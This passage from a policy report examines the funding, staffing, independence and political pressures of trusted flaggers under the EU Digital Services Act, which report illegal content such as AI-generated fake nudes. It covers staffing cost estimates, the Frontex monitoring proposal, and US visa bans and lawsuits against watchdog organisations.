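These organisations also have no right to be told about problems. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but the AI Act does not require the Office to pass those reports on to hotlines or consumer groups. The rules on labelling deepfakes are meant to inform people who see the image. Labels may also help analysts, but someone who makes a fake nude to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to label it.

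Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline and, unlike Article 53 of the DSA, does not give the complainant the right to be heard and kept informed. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer directly to the AI Office, but civil society organisations have no equivalent right. Consumer organisations that meet certain conditions can also go to court on behalf of a group of consumers over a breach of the Act.

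The right to complain has become more useful this month because the EU has added a ban on AI nudification tools to the Act. An organisation such as Permesso Negato can now complain about a nudify app itself, as well as the photos people make with it. To make the complaint convincing, it will probably want to show what the app does to an ordinary photo, which requires a volunteer, an account and time to run the test.

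## Money, staff and skills

One volunteer with an account may be able to test a nudify app in an afternoon. Sending notices all year takes paid staff, and Article 22 of the DSA provides no money for them. Brandstätter (2025) pointed out in *EU guidance on Digital Services Act 'trusted flaggers'* that the trusted flagger scheme depends on flaggers having enough money while staying independent. This is difficult because almost anyone able to fund a flagger has some interest in what it reports.

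### What seven flaggers told researchers

For *There is literally zero funding*, Marie-Therese Sekwenz, Kyle Beadle and Simon Parkin emailed all 46 trusted flaggers on the EU register on 30 October 2025, and seven agreed to an interview of about an hour. The researchers spoke to eight people, because one organisation sent two. Some worked on illegal products, others on hate or harm between individuals, and one managed a hotline. Several asked to meet other flaggers, so the researchers also held a 90-minute online workshop, which seven people from five of the organisations attended.

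The work begins before an organisation sends its first notice. One organisation took six or seven months to get its status, and several of its staff together spent more than 200 hours on the application, about five weeks of full-time work for one person. A trade association with a legal department can spare that time, but it would take up about 4% of a three-person charity's working hours for the year. One interviewee knew of organisations that do not apply because the work is unpaid.

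The status brought the interviewees more work but no extra money. One, a researcher, said there was "no specific budget allocated" for DSA work, which came on top of their other work. At another organisation, whoever has time that day does the flagging.

To report a single item, staff find it, check it, save the evidence and write the report. They then log when they sent the report, when the platform confirmed receipt and when the item came down, because they need these dates for their annual report. Removed accounts can also come back. One organisation had seen some large pages return after three removals, and had to start again each time.

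The platforms' forms slow this down further. Meta's form accepts 20 links at a time, and another platform accepts ten, on a page that closes after an hour. An analyst who has found the same image at 200 addresses would have to complete Meta's form ten times and the other one 20 times. One interviewee's organisation used to be able to email its reports instead. Another platform required a personal phone number to open an account, although staff had already used theirs for private accounts.

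In the workshop, flaggers admitted to typing extra links into Meta's free-text field to get round the limit on links, and worried that these would never reach the public records. They also disagreed about whether to time a platform's response from when they send a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. Some platforms send no acknowledgement, so the choice affects any claim about how quickly they act.

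The EU database of statements of reasons did little to help interviewees show what they had achieved. The researchers showed them its totals for decisions that platforms had attributed to trusted flaggers. One interviewee had sent dozens of reports and thought the database had counted fewer than ten. Another said that it "does not reflect reality". Interviewees could only guess why, and one wondered whether anyone was updating it properly. An organisation that cannot show what became of its notices will find it harder to persuade a funder to pay for this work.

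Some of the organisations had built or bought software to search platforms, including AI tools that list potentially illegal content. People still review the results. One organisation requires a second person to check every item, partly because platforms may try to discredit its evidence in court. This is sensible but takes more staff time.

A sample of seven organisations is too small to show how common these problems are. The researchers sent one email and no reminder, so flaggers with a grievance may have been keener to answer, while the most overworked may not have replied. Many participants had only recently gained the status, and some of their difficulties may have been temporary start-up problems. Agreement in the workshop is a weak check because everyone who attended came from an organisation that the researchers had already interviewed.

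The researchers did not speak to platforms or regulators either, so platforms had no chance to respond to one interviewee's suspicion that they make reporting awkward on purpose because removals cost them revenue. The suspicion may be right, but a limit on links may also help moderators to check each item. The researchers conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often, but their interviews only partly support this. One organisation that reports intellectual property violations had a very high success rate, but one platform declined a series of notices from another organisation, which turned to its Digital Services Coordinator.

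### How many people the notices need

Point de Contact's 29,640 notices in 2025 allow a rough estimate of the staff a busy flagger needs. If writing, sending and following up each notice takes ten minutes, the notices would take 4,940 hours. A full-time employee in France works 1,607 hours a year by law, so this would occupy about three people, not counting the time needed to assess incoming reports.

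If an analyst also needs an average of two minutes to assess a report, the 122,317 reports that Point de Contact received would take another 4,077 hours. The table adds these hours to the time spent on notices, then doubles the total because AI might double the workload.

| Assumption | Hours on notices | Hours on assessment | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices only, at the 2025 level | 4,940 | None | 3.1 |
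| Notices and assessment of every report, at the 2025 level | 4,940 | 4,077 | 5.6 |
| Reports and notices both double | 9,880 | 8,154 | 11.2 |
| Both double, and each extra report takes four minutes to assess | 9,880 | 12,232 | 13.8 |

The bottom row is the most realistic picture of growth caused by AI, because hash matching cannot spare analysts from looking at new images. The workload would grow by nearly two and a half times if the number of reports doubled. A doubling is plausible, since reports to Point de Contact nearly tripled in 2025, although nobody knows how much of that rise was due to AI. If many of the extra reports were duplicates or concerned legal material, the number of notices would grow more slowly.

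If each post costs €60,000 a year in salary and employer's contributions, the top row comes to about €185,000 and the bottom row to about €825,000. Rent, software and psychological support for people who look at abuse images would be extra.

Most of Point de Contact's notices probably take less than ten minutes. It sent 26,543 of its 29,640 notices to a single hosting company, nearly all about child abuse material, and software can fill in much of a notice of that kind. If those took one minute each and the rest ten, all the notices would take about 960 hours, or little more than half a post. A notice about a nudified photo of an adult takes far longer than ten minutes, because someone has to speak to the victim, explain why the image is illegal and argue with a platform that refuses to remove it. At an hour each, the 1,946 notices that e-Enfance sent as a trusted flagger would need 1.2 posts,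 twice as many as Point de Contact's. On these assumptions, a funder that judged need by the number of notices would give more to Point de Contact, even though e-Enfance needed more staff.

AI tools could reduce these hours, and Euroconsumers wants the Commission to accept their use as evidence of an applicant's expertise. The tools are most useful for searching, but one that finds ten times as many suspicious posts also gives analysts ten times as many to check, so an organisation that already has a backlog may need more staff.

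### Skills, and the regulators' own shortages

Another lawyer would help a hotline clear its backlog, but probably could not work out how a user got past an image generator's safeguards. The European AI & Society Fund recommends that foundations pay for coalitions of technologists and civil society groups, as some have done in the United States. Such coalitions make more sense than expecting every hotline to hire an engineer, because a small organisation may need one for only a few weeks a year.

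The Fund cites research on Grok and on gender bias in Facebook's job adverts as proof that outside investigators can prompt regulators to act. The Grok research, though, did more to establish the scale of the problem than to start the official response.

Technical staff are even harder to afford outside Europe. *AI and Civil Society*, published by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, calls for money to hire specialists, mentoring from more technical groups, and guides in as many languages as possible. The recommendations do not quantify the shortage, and much of this concerns organisations' own use of AI, such as building small language models. But a women's group that needs help to assess a cloned voice in a local language faces the same obstacles, and there may be no detection tool for that language.

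Some help would cost little. Flaggers at the workshop wanted regulators to keep an up-to-date list of each platform's contact points and reporting channels, because every new flagger now has to find them alone. They also suggested sharing templates. One interviewee wanted a model for notices and more detail on what the annual report must contain. The common form in the Commission's draft guidelines would make applying easier, but only for organisations that have already decided the status is worth having.

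The Digital Services Coordinators have also had staff shortages. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* drew on focus groups held in the autumn of 2024 with 12 people, eight of them from Coordinators in six small and medium-sized countries. Most of the teams working on the DSA had five to ten members, and only one had more than 20. Four of the six countries had not yet passed a law to implement the DSA, so some Coordinators could not recruit staff or approve flaggers. Many Coordinators had started out as telecoms regulators with little experience of illegal content. They needed the flaggers' knowledge but did not have enough staff to deal with flaggers quickly.

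Participants had little confidence in the trusted flagger system. "Why would an NGO work for free?" one asked. Some described well-established organisations whose applications had failed repeatedly. These were the views of a dozen people, and one of the publishers was Civitates, which wants more public funding for such groups. The number of flaggers has since grown from ten to 90, so the lack of pay has not deterred everyone, though it may have deterred some kinds of organisation more than others.

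MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) covers more countries. MedDMO, a Mediterranean network that studies online disinformation, surveyed 14 of the 27 national Coordinators between 3 June and 15 July 2026. It calls the survey exploratory and assumes that the DSA's daily operation depends on national institutions, resources and coordination. An understaffed Coordinator directly affects flaggers, who turn to it when a platform ignores them.

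### Who pays, and who can stop paying

All seven organisations in the interview study published their sources of income, which included government money, donations, corporate memberships and, in some cases, platforms. One interviewee understood that a trusted flagger could accept no more than a negligible amount from platforms. The Commission's draft guidelines are more relaxed and, according to Euroconsumers, describe platform funding as "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. BVDW's *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026) welcomes this position on behalf of the German digital industry.

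**Public grants** pay for much hotline work. The EU covers up to half the cost of the national Safer Internet Centres, to which many European hotlines belong, and each centre has to find the rest. In the United States, NCMEC depends heavily on federal grants. A government or parliament can cut this money at the next budget, and grants often run for only a few years, which makes it hard to keep trained analysts. Lenoir (2024), in *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers*, warned that an association with 80% of its income from a government agency could raise concerns. Even if its notices were accurate, a user whose post was removed could reasonably ask whether the state was behind it.

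Even generous grants may not cover flagging. Democracy Reporting International praised Germany for planning grants of up to €300,000, enough to pay three analysts for more than a year and a half, but the grants were for research, not for submitting notices. The EU may soon pay its own officials to flag content, which many charities do without a budget. Jahangir reported that in October 2026 the Commission proposed an online monitoring centre at its border agency, Frontex, which would seek trusted flagger status.

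**Membership fees from industry** support the IWF. Larger companies pay more, and in return for their fees members can use its hash lists and its list of pages to block. The income is fairly secure because companies need the lists to keep abuse images off their services. With many members, the IWF could survive losing one, but losing several large ones together would hurt it badly. Relying on these fees could lead it to go easy on the companies that fund it, though its record suggests that it can resist. In December 2023 it publicly criticised Meta, a member, for encrypting Messenger by default.

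This funding model would be hard to copy for other forms of AI misuse. Almost every company wants to keep child abuse images off its servers, and many have legal duties to deal with them. A platform has less reason to pay an organisation that argues with it about fake nudes of adults or the adverts it sells. EU flaggers also have to show that they are independent of platforms, a requirement that does not apply to the IWF because it is British.

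Foundations pay for many of the investigations that companies and governments would rather not fund. Their grants make watchdogs less dependent on both platforms and the state, but a foundation's board can change its priorities on its own. In 2023 the Open Society Foundations, a major funder of human rights groups, announced that it would end much of its work inside the EU. Foundations also tend to prefer new projects to routine ones, so a study of Grok is more likely to get a grant than a hotline that handles reports every day of the year.

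**Members' dues** are the hardest income for an outsider to cut, because thousands of people would have to leave at once. Consumer organisations funded by subscriptions can use some of this money to report scam adverts. But subscribers mostly want advice and product tests, and a victim of a nudified photo needs help long before she would think of joining. Organisations that collect dues can also have ties to companies. Euroconsumers describes partnerships with businesses, including platforms, as a normal part of its work. It wants Coordinators to ask for details of particular funding arrangements only when there are concrete signs of a problem.

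Trade associations are also funded by members' dues. They have the strongest reason to pay for flagging, because a brand that gets a thousand adverts for fake handbags removed may recover some of the lost sales. Lenoir noted that business flaggers have a clear business model, while groups that represent victims have to look for money elsewhere. This is consistent with the interviews, in which the organisation that reported intellectual property violations had a lawyer, someone to deal with platforms, and AI software that scanned for infringing content. Without other funding, organisations that protect products will tend to dominate the register.

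A levy on platforms would make the companies pay without letting them choose the recipients. Very large platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee for DSA supervision, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. The fee raised around €45 million in its first year. The European AI & Society Fund wants some of this money, and some of the fines, to go to civil society.

The sums are modest. If half of the 90 trusted flaggers are civil society organisations, funding three posts at each, at €60,000 per post, would cost €8.1 million a year, less than a fifth of that first year's fee. The €120 million fine on X would pay for these posts for almost 15 years, if the court upholds it.

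The law is a bigger obstacle than the cost. The DSA ties the supervisory fee to the Commission's own costs, so using it to fund charities would probably require an amendment. Meta and TikTok have already challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set what they owed, because the Commission had adopted its calculation method through the wrong legal procedure. Fines normally go into the general EU budget. They would also be an unreliable source of income, since flaggers would receive nothing in a year when platforms obeyed the law. Flaggers who depended on fines would have a financial interest in platforms breaking the law.

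A levy can change who controls funding, as it did in Britain's gambling industry. Since April 2025 gambling companies have had to pay a levy towards research, prevention and treatment. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year. The levy replaced voluntary donations, many of which went to the charity GambleAware. Public bodies now decide how to spend the money, and GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026. A levy on platforms could likewise make hotlines depend on a public body for grants instead of on companies.

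### Cuts since 2025

The largest loss came from the United States. In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid, and in March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced the cancellation of 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the government's aid agency. USAID closed on 1 July. Congress had set aside $268 million for independent media and the free flow of information that year, according to Reporters Without Borders. Internews, which reviewed Meta's Trusted Partner programme, was among the organisations that relied heavily on US government money.

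Most organisations with this funding were outside the EU, where voluntary channels are often the only priority route to a platform.

Other governments have changed their priorities. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. In April the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation. Germany's family minister, Karin Prien, announced an overhaul of Demokratie leben!, a federal programme that has supported work against online hate, including that of REspect!, the country's first trusted flagger.

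There appear to be no public figures for the total funding that hotlines, flaggers and watchdogs have lost, or for how much of that funding had paid for work on AI misuse. Some of the damage will also be hard to see. If one of Meta's partners closes its office, Meta receives fewer reports from that country, and its statistics look the same as if there had been less to report. Replacement money from the EU is some way off, because its next multiannual budget does not start until 2028.

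### Whose cost it is

One objection to public funding is that removing illegal content is the platforms' job. If a charity finds the content for them, they save on moderators, and taxpayers or donors pay for the work through grants to the charity. One interviewee described the trusted flagger system as "a way to externalize the responsibility" of companies that profit from what users post. Another interviewee's organisation had looked for ways to make platforms put more of their own resources into moderation. Meta cut its EU moderation staff in 2026, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

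The objection is most convincing for copies of known images. A host could find these itself with a hash list, so paying an analyst to report them one by one saves the host money. The objection is much weaker where the company lacks the information it needs, as with a realistic fake nude, because someone has to talk to the victim.

A watchdog that may have to criticise a platform needs funding that the platform cannot withdraw. Companies are unlikely to fund work that checks on them. AI Forensics measured Grok's output again after X announced its changes, and X would have had little reason to pay for that. Companies can also end voluntary support, as Meta did with its American fact-checkers.

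A levy would answer much of the objection, because the platforms would pay for the outside work. Paying flaggers per notice would reward an organisation for sending thousands of easy notices and penalise it for spending a day on a contested deepfake. A grant for three analysts over five years would cost about €900,000 on the same assumptions, and would let them spend as long as they needed on difficult cases.

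## Independence, mistakes and political pressure

Even an analyst with a whole day to examine a contested deepfake may misjudge it. A fake video of a minister boasting about his expenses could be defamation in one country and protected satire in another. If a trusted flagger reports the video, the platform must review that report before those from ordinary users. Critics say that flaggers use this privilege to get lawful speech removed, that they act for governments, and that nobody holds them to account. Others complain that only some groups can become flaggers.

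### Lawful speech

In June, a Commission official told the advisory board of the German Digital Services Coordinator that she had not noticed such an intense debate about flaggers' legal status outside Germany, according to *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 8. Sitzung des Beirates* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The Coordinator, which is part of the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, helped to start the debate. When it approved REspect! as the country's first flagger in October 2024, the agency's president announced that platforms could now remove "illegal content, hate and fake news" very quickly, although much hateful speech and most false claims are legal. The agency later reworded the announcement so that "illegal" applied to all three, but by then several politicians were talking about censorship.

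The regulator states that neither it nor the flaggers remove content or order its removal, and that platforms make the decision (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). Democratic members of the US House Judiciary Committee made the same point after the committee's Republican majority published an interim report in July 2025 on the "foreign censorship threat" from the DSA. They cited an expert, Josephine Ballon, who had said that flaggers "don't have a magic delete button". Her description of the law was correct, but The European Conservative, a magazine hostile to the flaggers, pointed out that the Democrats had not mentioned her role as a managing director of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse and is itself a trusted flagger.

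EFF and ARTICLE 19 fear that platforms will decide carelessly when a notice comes from a flagger, even though the decision is their own. The many refusals by Meta and X show that platforms do not simply obey flaggers, but they do not show that moderators were right about the items they did remove.

How much a platform needs to check a notice depends partly on how carefully the flagger has checked it. HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers 420 notices from June to December 2025. Someone with at least the first German state examination in law assesses every item, and HateAid reports only items that break German law, not those that break only a platform's rules. Its staff do not use AI to search for content, and 85% of the items came from their work with victims. Platforms did not reply to a quarter of the notices. When they announced a decision, they removed the item 91% of the time.

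One of HateAid's sample notices concerns a comment that called a woman one of the most repulsive people the world had ever had to put up with and said that the sight of her face made the writer want to vomit. HateAid argued that this was criminal insult because it degraded her without making a factual point. An American court would almost certainly protect the comment, and German judges do not always agree on what counts as criminal insult. In 2019 a Berlin court found all 22 abusive Facebook comments about the politician Renate Künast lawful. After she challenged the decision, the Berlin courts ruled that 12 were unlawful, and the Constitutional Court then held that those courts had not properly weighed her rights when ruling on the other ten.

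The platforms' reporting forms make such cases harder to judge. HateAid's notice about the insult is more than 1,000 characters long, but TikTok allows 400 characters to explain why an item is illegal, and YouTube allows 200. A moderator may therefore have to weigh free speech against personal honour from two or three sentences, and may be tempted to rely on the sender's reputation.

Other flaggers need not be as strict as HateAid. In *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin note, citing the legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof, that nothing stops an organisation with trusted flagger status from also reporting content that it considers harmful but that may be legal. Debunk.org, for example, judged adverts by Meta's own rules. Few people would defend those adverts, but the same practice would be more worrying if a flagger applied it to political posts. Article 22 gives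 priority only to notices about illegal content, so a platform that wants to respect that distinction has to separate the two kinds of report itself.

There is no good evidence on how often trusted flaggers' notices lead to wrongful removals. No well-documented case seems to exist of a platform removing a lawful post because of a trusted flagger under the DSA and later restoring it, but nobody seems to have searched for such cases systematically. Flaggers must report what platforms did with their notices, but they do not have to report whether a removal was later reversed.

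Meta attributed 442 removals on Facebook and Instagram to trusted flaggers in the first half of 2025. If one in ten had been wrong, that would be 44 posts across the EU in six months. Meta removed 38 million posts on its own initiative in the same period, and an error rate of only one in a thousand would mean 38,000 wrongful removals. The platforms' own software is therefore the first concern for lawful speech in general. However, 44 wrongful removals would be more worrying if the posts all criticised the same government.

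American critics also object that European law affects what Americans can read. The committee's report argued that platforms usually apply one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure changes those rules for everyone. The figures for flaggers partly support this. Meta based all 442 removals on its own policies, which normally apply everywhere, so a notice from Berlin can lead Meta to remove a post in Ohio. But this can happen only if the post breaks the American company's own rules, which would have entitled it to remove the post without any notice.

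### Flaggers and the state

Some flaggers receive public money, and a few belong to public bodies. The Bundesnetzagentur disclosed in its decision that REspect! was receiving funds from a federal programme and a Bavarian ministry when it applied. REspect! also works closely with the police. According to its *Kennzahlen 2025* (2026), staff send anything they consider criminal to the federal criminal police, who involve the police of the relevant state. If the legal review confirms the initial suspicion and the post is still online, REspect! asks the platform to delete it.

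This procedure protects lawful speech better than a notice that one employee sends alone. It also supports critics' view that the flagger is tied to the state, because the same report can lead to both the removal of a post and a criminal investigation. The main drawback for victims is the wait. A week's delay may add little to the harm from an insult, but a nudified photo can reach a whole school by the next morning.

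In HateAid's *Statement from Trusted Flaggers on the Digital Services Act negotiations* (2022), several non-profits warned that the public might see cooperation between flaggers and national Coordinators as "state interference". They wanted the Commission to be able to award trusted flagger status independently. The final law left the decision to the Coordinators, so organisations such as HateAid depend on a national regulator for the status.

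Jahangir and colleagues observed in 2024 that civil society organisations in some countries have little trust in their regulators, and that it was unclear how Coordinators would deal with government overreach. In Hungary, according to the European Commission's register, the Coordinator that approved the national hotline is the media authority, NMHH. The hotline belongs to NMHH, so its approval was not independent, and NMHH would have to investigate itself if a platform complained about the hotline's notices. The hotline may still do excellent work on child abuse images.

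According to the Global Network Initiative, a government that can already order a post removed might still use a flagger because flagging is less accountable. It says that orders under Article 9 of the DSA come with judicial oversight and that companies report on them individually, while a flagger reports only once a year. This slightly overstates the difference, since the DSA also lets administrative authorities issue orders without a judge. But an order must name the authority, cite the law, give reasons and explain how to challenge it. A flagger's notice goes only to the platform, and the person whose post is removed may never learn that a public body was behind it.

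### Frontex and paragraph 31

The Commission's draft guidelines try to keep flagging separate from the power to order removals. In paragraph 31, which Jahangir quotes, the Commission tells Coordinators that national authorities able to issue removal orders "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". An authority without such powers may have the status, and so may a department of an authority that has them, if the department has enough autonomy and cannot issue orders itself.

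In the guidelines' example of good practice, a Coordinator turns down a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms could not tell in what capacity the authority was writing to them. In their example of poor practice, a platform treats notices from an independent department of an authority as orders.

On 27 October 2026, five months after publishing this draft, the Commission made a proposal that tests it. The proposal, part of a reform of the EU's border agency, Frontex, would create an Online Monitoring and Response Centre to watch public social media content, notify platforms of illegal material and apply for trusted flagger status. The Commission says it needs the centre because smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over information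 about users.

Frontex probably passes the test in paragraph 31 if Coordinators apply it literally, because the paragraph concerns national authorities that can issue orders. Frontex is an EU agency and could only ask others to issue them. Asha Allen, who runs the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts the Commission's draft. It does contradict the draft's purpose, but a conflict with the wording is harder to show.

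Suppose Frontex notifies TikTok of a smuggler's advert for a Channel crossing and TikTok declines to remove it. Frontex can then ask a national authority for an order against the advert. TikTok's staff will know this when the next notice arrives, and will probably find it simpler to agree. As in the Commission's good-practice example, the platform would be unable to tell a request from a command. The smuggler's advert should come down anyway, but a hurried moderator might treat a volunteer group's post telling migrants whom to call if their boat is sinking the same way.

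A coalition of 28 organisations has asked the European Commission to withdraw its plan to give Frontex trusted flagger status. The coalition expects platforms to treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders" and doubts that national authorities would independently assess a request from an EU agency. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, adds that the agency has a poor record of protecting people from serious human rights violations. The Commission maintains that its proposal keeps notices distinct from orders because platforms would still decide on each notice.

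The scope of the monitoring is a separate problem. Jahangir reports that it would include content related to disinformation and to the "instrumentalization" of migration, meaning its use by other governments to pressure the EU. A false post about border policy is usually legal, so reporting it is outside a flagger's role. The centre could also work with authorities outside the EU to respond to what it finds.

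Frontex would presumably apply in Poland, where it has its headquarters. The Polish Coordinator would then have to judge whether an agency backed by the Commission is independent, and platforms would receive notices from an agency whose backer can fine the largest of them. The simplest way to fix paragraph 31 would be to make it cover any public body that can issue or request a removal order. The European Parliament and member states could also write a different rule into the Frontex regulation.

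### What happens when a flagger gets it wrong

The DSA has several checks on flaggers, most of which depend on somebody complaining. The routine check is disclosure, first in the application and then in the annual report. The annual reports are useful when they appear, but Coordinators do not seem to insist on them. By June 2026 the German Coordinator had received reports for 2025 from HateAid and the consumer federation, vzbv, but only an interim report and some publications from REspect!, which had held flagger status for 20 months.

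Coordinators can also be strict when they assess applications. Germany had received 37 applications by then. Its Coordinator had approved four and refused 17, applicants had withdrawn nine, and seven were pending. One rejected applicant has gone to court. A refusal rate of about 80% among decided cases does not suggest favouritism, though it does not show that the approved organisations work accurately.

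A person whose post is removed can complain to the platform, which must not leave the answer to software alone. They can also take the dispute to an out-of-court body, usually free of charge, or go to court. Non-profit organisations may complain on a user's behalf, and platforms must give those complaints priority, much as they do with flaggers' notices. These organisations are therefore a counterpart to flaggers for people who want content to stay up, though they have attracted far less attention.

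If users win many such complaints, the platform may notice that the same flagger sent the original notices. When a flagger has sent a significant number of inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, the platform must inform the Coordinator that approved the flagger. If the Coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status until the investigation ends. If it finds that the organisation no longer meets the conditions, it must withdraw the status after giving the organisation a chance to respond. According to a research paper for the German parliament, the Bundestag, platforms have a separate duty to warn anyone, including flaggers, who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that sender's notices for a time.

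No flagger appears to have had its status suspended or withdrawn so far. The DSA obliges Coordinators to report both to the Commission, and the Commission's April register mentioned neither. The flaggers may all deserve their status, but the result would be the same if nobody were checking. Most users don't appeal, and those who do seldom learn who sent the notice. A platform gains little by documenting a flagger's mistakes when it can refuse the notices. The Coordinators have small teams, and the Bundesnetzagentur emphasises that it does not assess whether content is illegal. It could hardly investigate a flagger for inaccuracy without doing so for at least a sample of notices.

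Opinions differ on how much evidence a platform should provide when it reports a flagger. According to eco, paragraph 100 of the draft guidelines would make the platform carry out a detailed assessment first. eco thinks substantial evidence should be enough, since investigating is the Coordinator's job. eco is right that the Coordinator should investigate, but an investigation automatically suspends the flagger, and a platform may want to be rid of an organisation that criticises it in public. Losing priority for a few months would badly hurt a charity with three analysts, so it seems fair to ask the platform to show its evidence first.

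### Who gets to take part

The most detailed research on who takes part in enforcing the DSA concerns systemic risks, the broad dangers that the largest platforms must assess and reduce. For a study published in February 2026, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin held a one-day workshop in Paris with 14 people, including researchers, staff of digital rights groups, a journalist and an organiser for content moderators. They also held 21 interviews, some with people far from Brussels, such as members of marginalised communities and of organisations in smaller or poorer member states. They chose participants for variety, so the study can identify obstacles but not measure how common they are.

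They describe three kinds of inequality. Some organisations lack money, for instance to travel to a consultation or do research. Others are left out of discussions because they know nobody in Brussels or because officials do not think their views are relevant. A third group takes part, but regulators give its concerns less attention because they do not match the regulators' priorities.

One interviewee had heard from the Commission that it did not want "anecdotal evidence", and others thought that it took large quantitative studies most seriously. Few organisations can produce such studies. A watchdog that counts 20,000 images from Grok will get a hearing, but a women's shelter that has helped ten clients with fake nudes may have learned things about the harm that no count would reveal. Some participants from minority rights groups wanted regulators to give more weight to this kind of evidence.

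A small organisation has one advantage when it sends notices, because a platform has to decide on each one, whatever the sender's connections in Brussels. Lack of money matters just as much here, however, because an organisation that cannot afford weeks of unpaid work on an application will not become a flagger. People in the five member states that still had no flagger in early November cannot always rely on one abroad. HateAid, for example, only reports content in German or English.

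One reply is that flaggers are not supposed to represent anyone. Article 22 requires expertise and accuracy, and Correia de Carvalho and Griffin themselves stress that civil society organisations do not directly represent the public. This reasoning works for child abuse images, where analysts in Sweden and Greece should usually reach similar conclusions. It is less convincing for harassment, since people outside a community may not recognise a slur or a threat. Civil society groups also disagree with one another. Some in the study want platforms to remove more hate speech, while others want to limit removals to protect free expression.

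### Proposals for reform

In the consultation on the draft guidelines, the Global Network Initiative objected that flagger status has no end date, so a flagger could keep its privileges after its staff, funding or government had changed. It wants flaggers to reapply periodically and show that they meet minimum standards, but it gives details only for those with government links, which would have to apply afresh every two years. Coordinators can already set a time limit, as Ireland's does by awarding the status for three years.

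Re-applying would be a burden for small organisations. If it took the 200 hours that one flagger spent on its first application, doing it every two years would take up about 6% of one analyst's working time. The Initiative's narrower version is better because public bodies have more staff and are its main concern. Its suggested standard, which counts how many notices are precise and well substantiated, is less satisfactory because a notice can be both and still be wrong about the law.

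The Initiative calls on platforms to publish rejection rates, but not the rejected notices, which would often identify the people concerned. It also wants flaggers to explain how they stay independent of the police and other parts of the state, whereas the draft covers only independence from platforms. Such an explanation would take little effort, and it would have helped REspect! answer its critics.

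EFF and ARTICLE 19 argue that Coordinators should generally not give flagger status to law enforcement authorities. They also warn against assuming that flaggers' observations show everything that is wrong with a platform. Much illegal content spreads because of how a service recommends posts, which individual notices won't reveal. eco shares the concern about public bodies and doubts that platforms could tell a non-binding notice from an order if both came from the same authority. It wants flaggers that represent private interests to say whose interests they represent. It also suggests that Coordinators check whether an applicant usually sends notices to the company best placed to act, since a hosting firm may only be able to remove one image by switching off a whole site.

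Euroconsumers' *Input to the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Trusted Flagger Mechanism* (2026), by contrast, proposes limiting questions about funding to cases with concrete signs of a problem. Euroconsumers argues that partnerships with companies give consumer groups useful information. That may well be true, but Euroconsumers has such partnerships itself, and financial influence rarely leaves concrete signs. A flagger that favoured a sponsor would just send fewer notices about it. Asking every applicant for a list of funders and contracts is a small burden compared with the risk of missing such influence.

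Euroconsumers' proposals on withdrawing flagger status are sounder. It wants a flagger under investigation to see the findings and have a reasonable time to reply, and it wants Coordinators to distinguish a first mistake from repeated failures. Small organisations would benefit most, since they are the least likely to have a lawyer available.

### Visa bans and lawsuits

Critics can also target the people who do the work. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. They included Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who run HateAid, and Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The others were Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted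 the DSA.

Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, so the ban put him at risk of deportation. He sued, and within two days a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The two HateAid directors live in Germany, where the ban has no effect on their organisation's status, and HateAid published its report on its notices as usual in March. But the directors can no longer visit the United States, where most of the platforms they deal with are based.

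HateAid also seems worried about losing access to online services. Its website has a section on the US sanctions, and in October 2026 it was seeking supporters for a campaign to free itself from the power of big technology companies. The campaign's title is based on an imagined error message saying that the organisation cannot be reached. HateAid's work consists of receiving links from victims and sending forms to platforms, which would be hard to do without email or cloud storage.

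Companies have taken civil society organisations to court. In 2023 X sued CCDH over its research on hate speech on the platform, partly because of how CCDH had obtained the data. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. X also sued Media Matters, an American watchdog that had found adverts next to pro-Nazi posts. A judge in Texas allowed that case to go ahead in August 2024. Media Matters had laid off staff a few months earlier, which it blamed on legal attacks against it.

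CCDH won in the trial court and Media Matters did not, but both had to pay for lawyers before any court had decided whether their research was sound. Lenoir had warned that such cases take time and money away from organisations' work, and that flaggers can become political targets around elections. A platform has less reason to sue over a notice, which it can reject, than over a published study that drives away advertisers. Watchdogs that investigate a whole product are therefore more exposed to lawsuits than hotlines that report single images.

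EFF and ARTICLE 19 want the EU to create ways to shield flaggers from abusive campaigns, but do not specify any. A 2024 EU directive against lawsuits meant to silence public debate may already provide part of this protection. It lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border claims early and refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU. Member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law. The directive could help HateAid if an American company sued it in Texas, but it does not protect a British organisation such as CCDH, and it cannot lift a visa ban.
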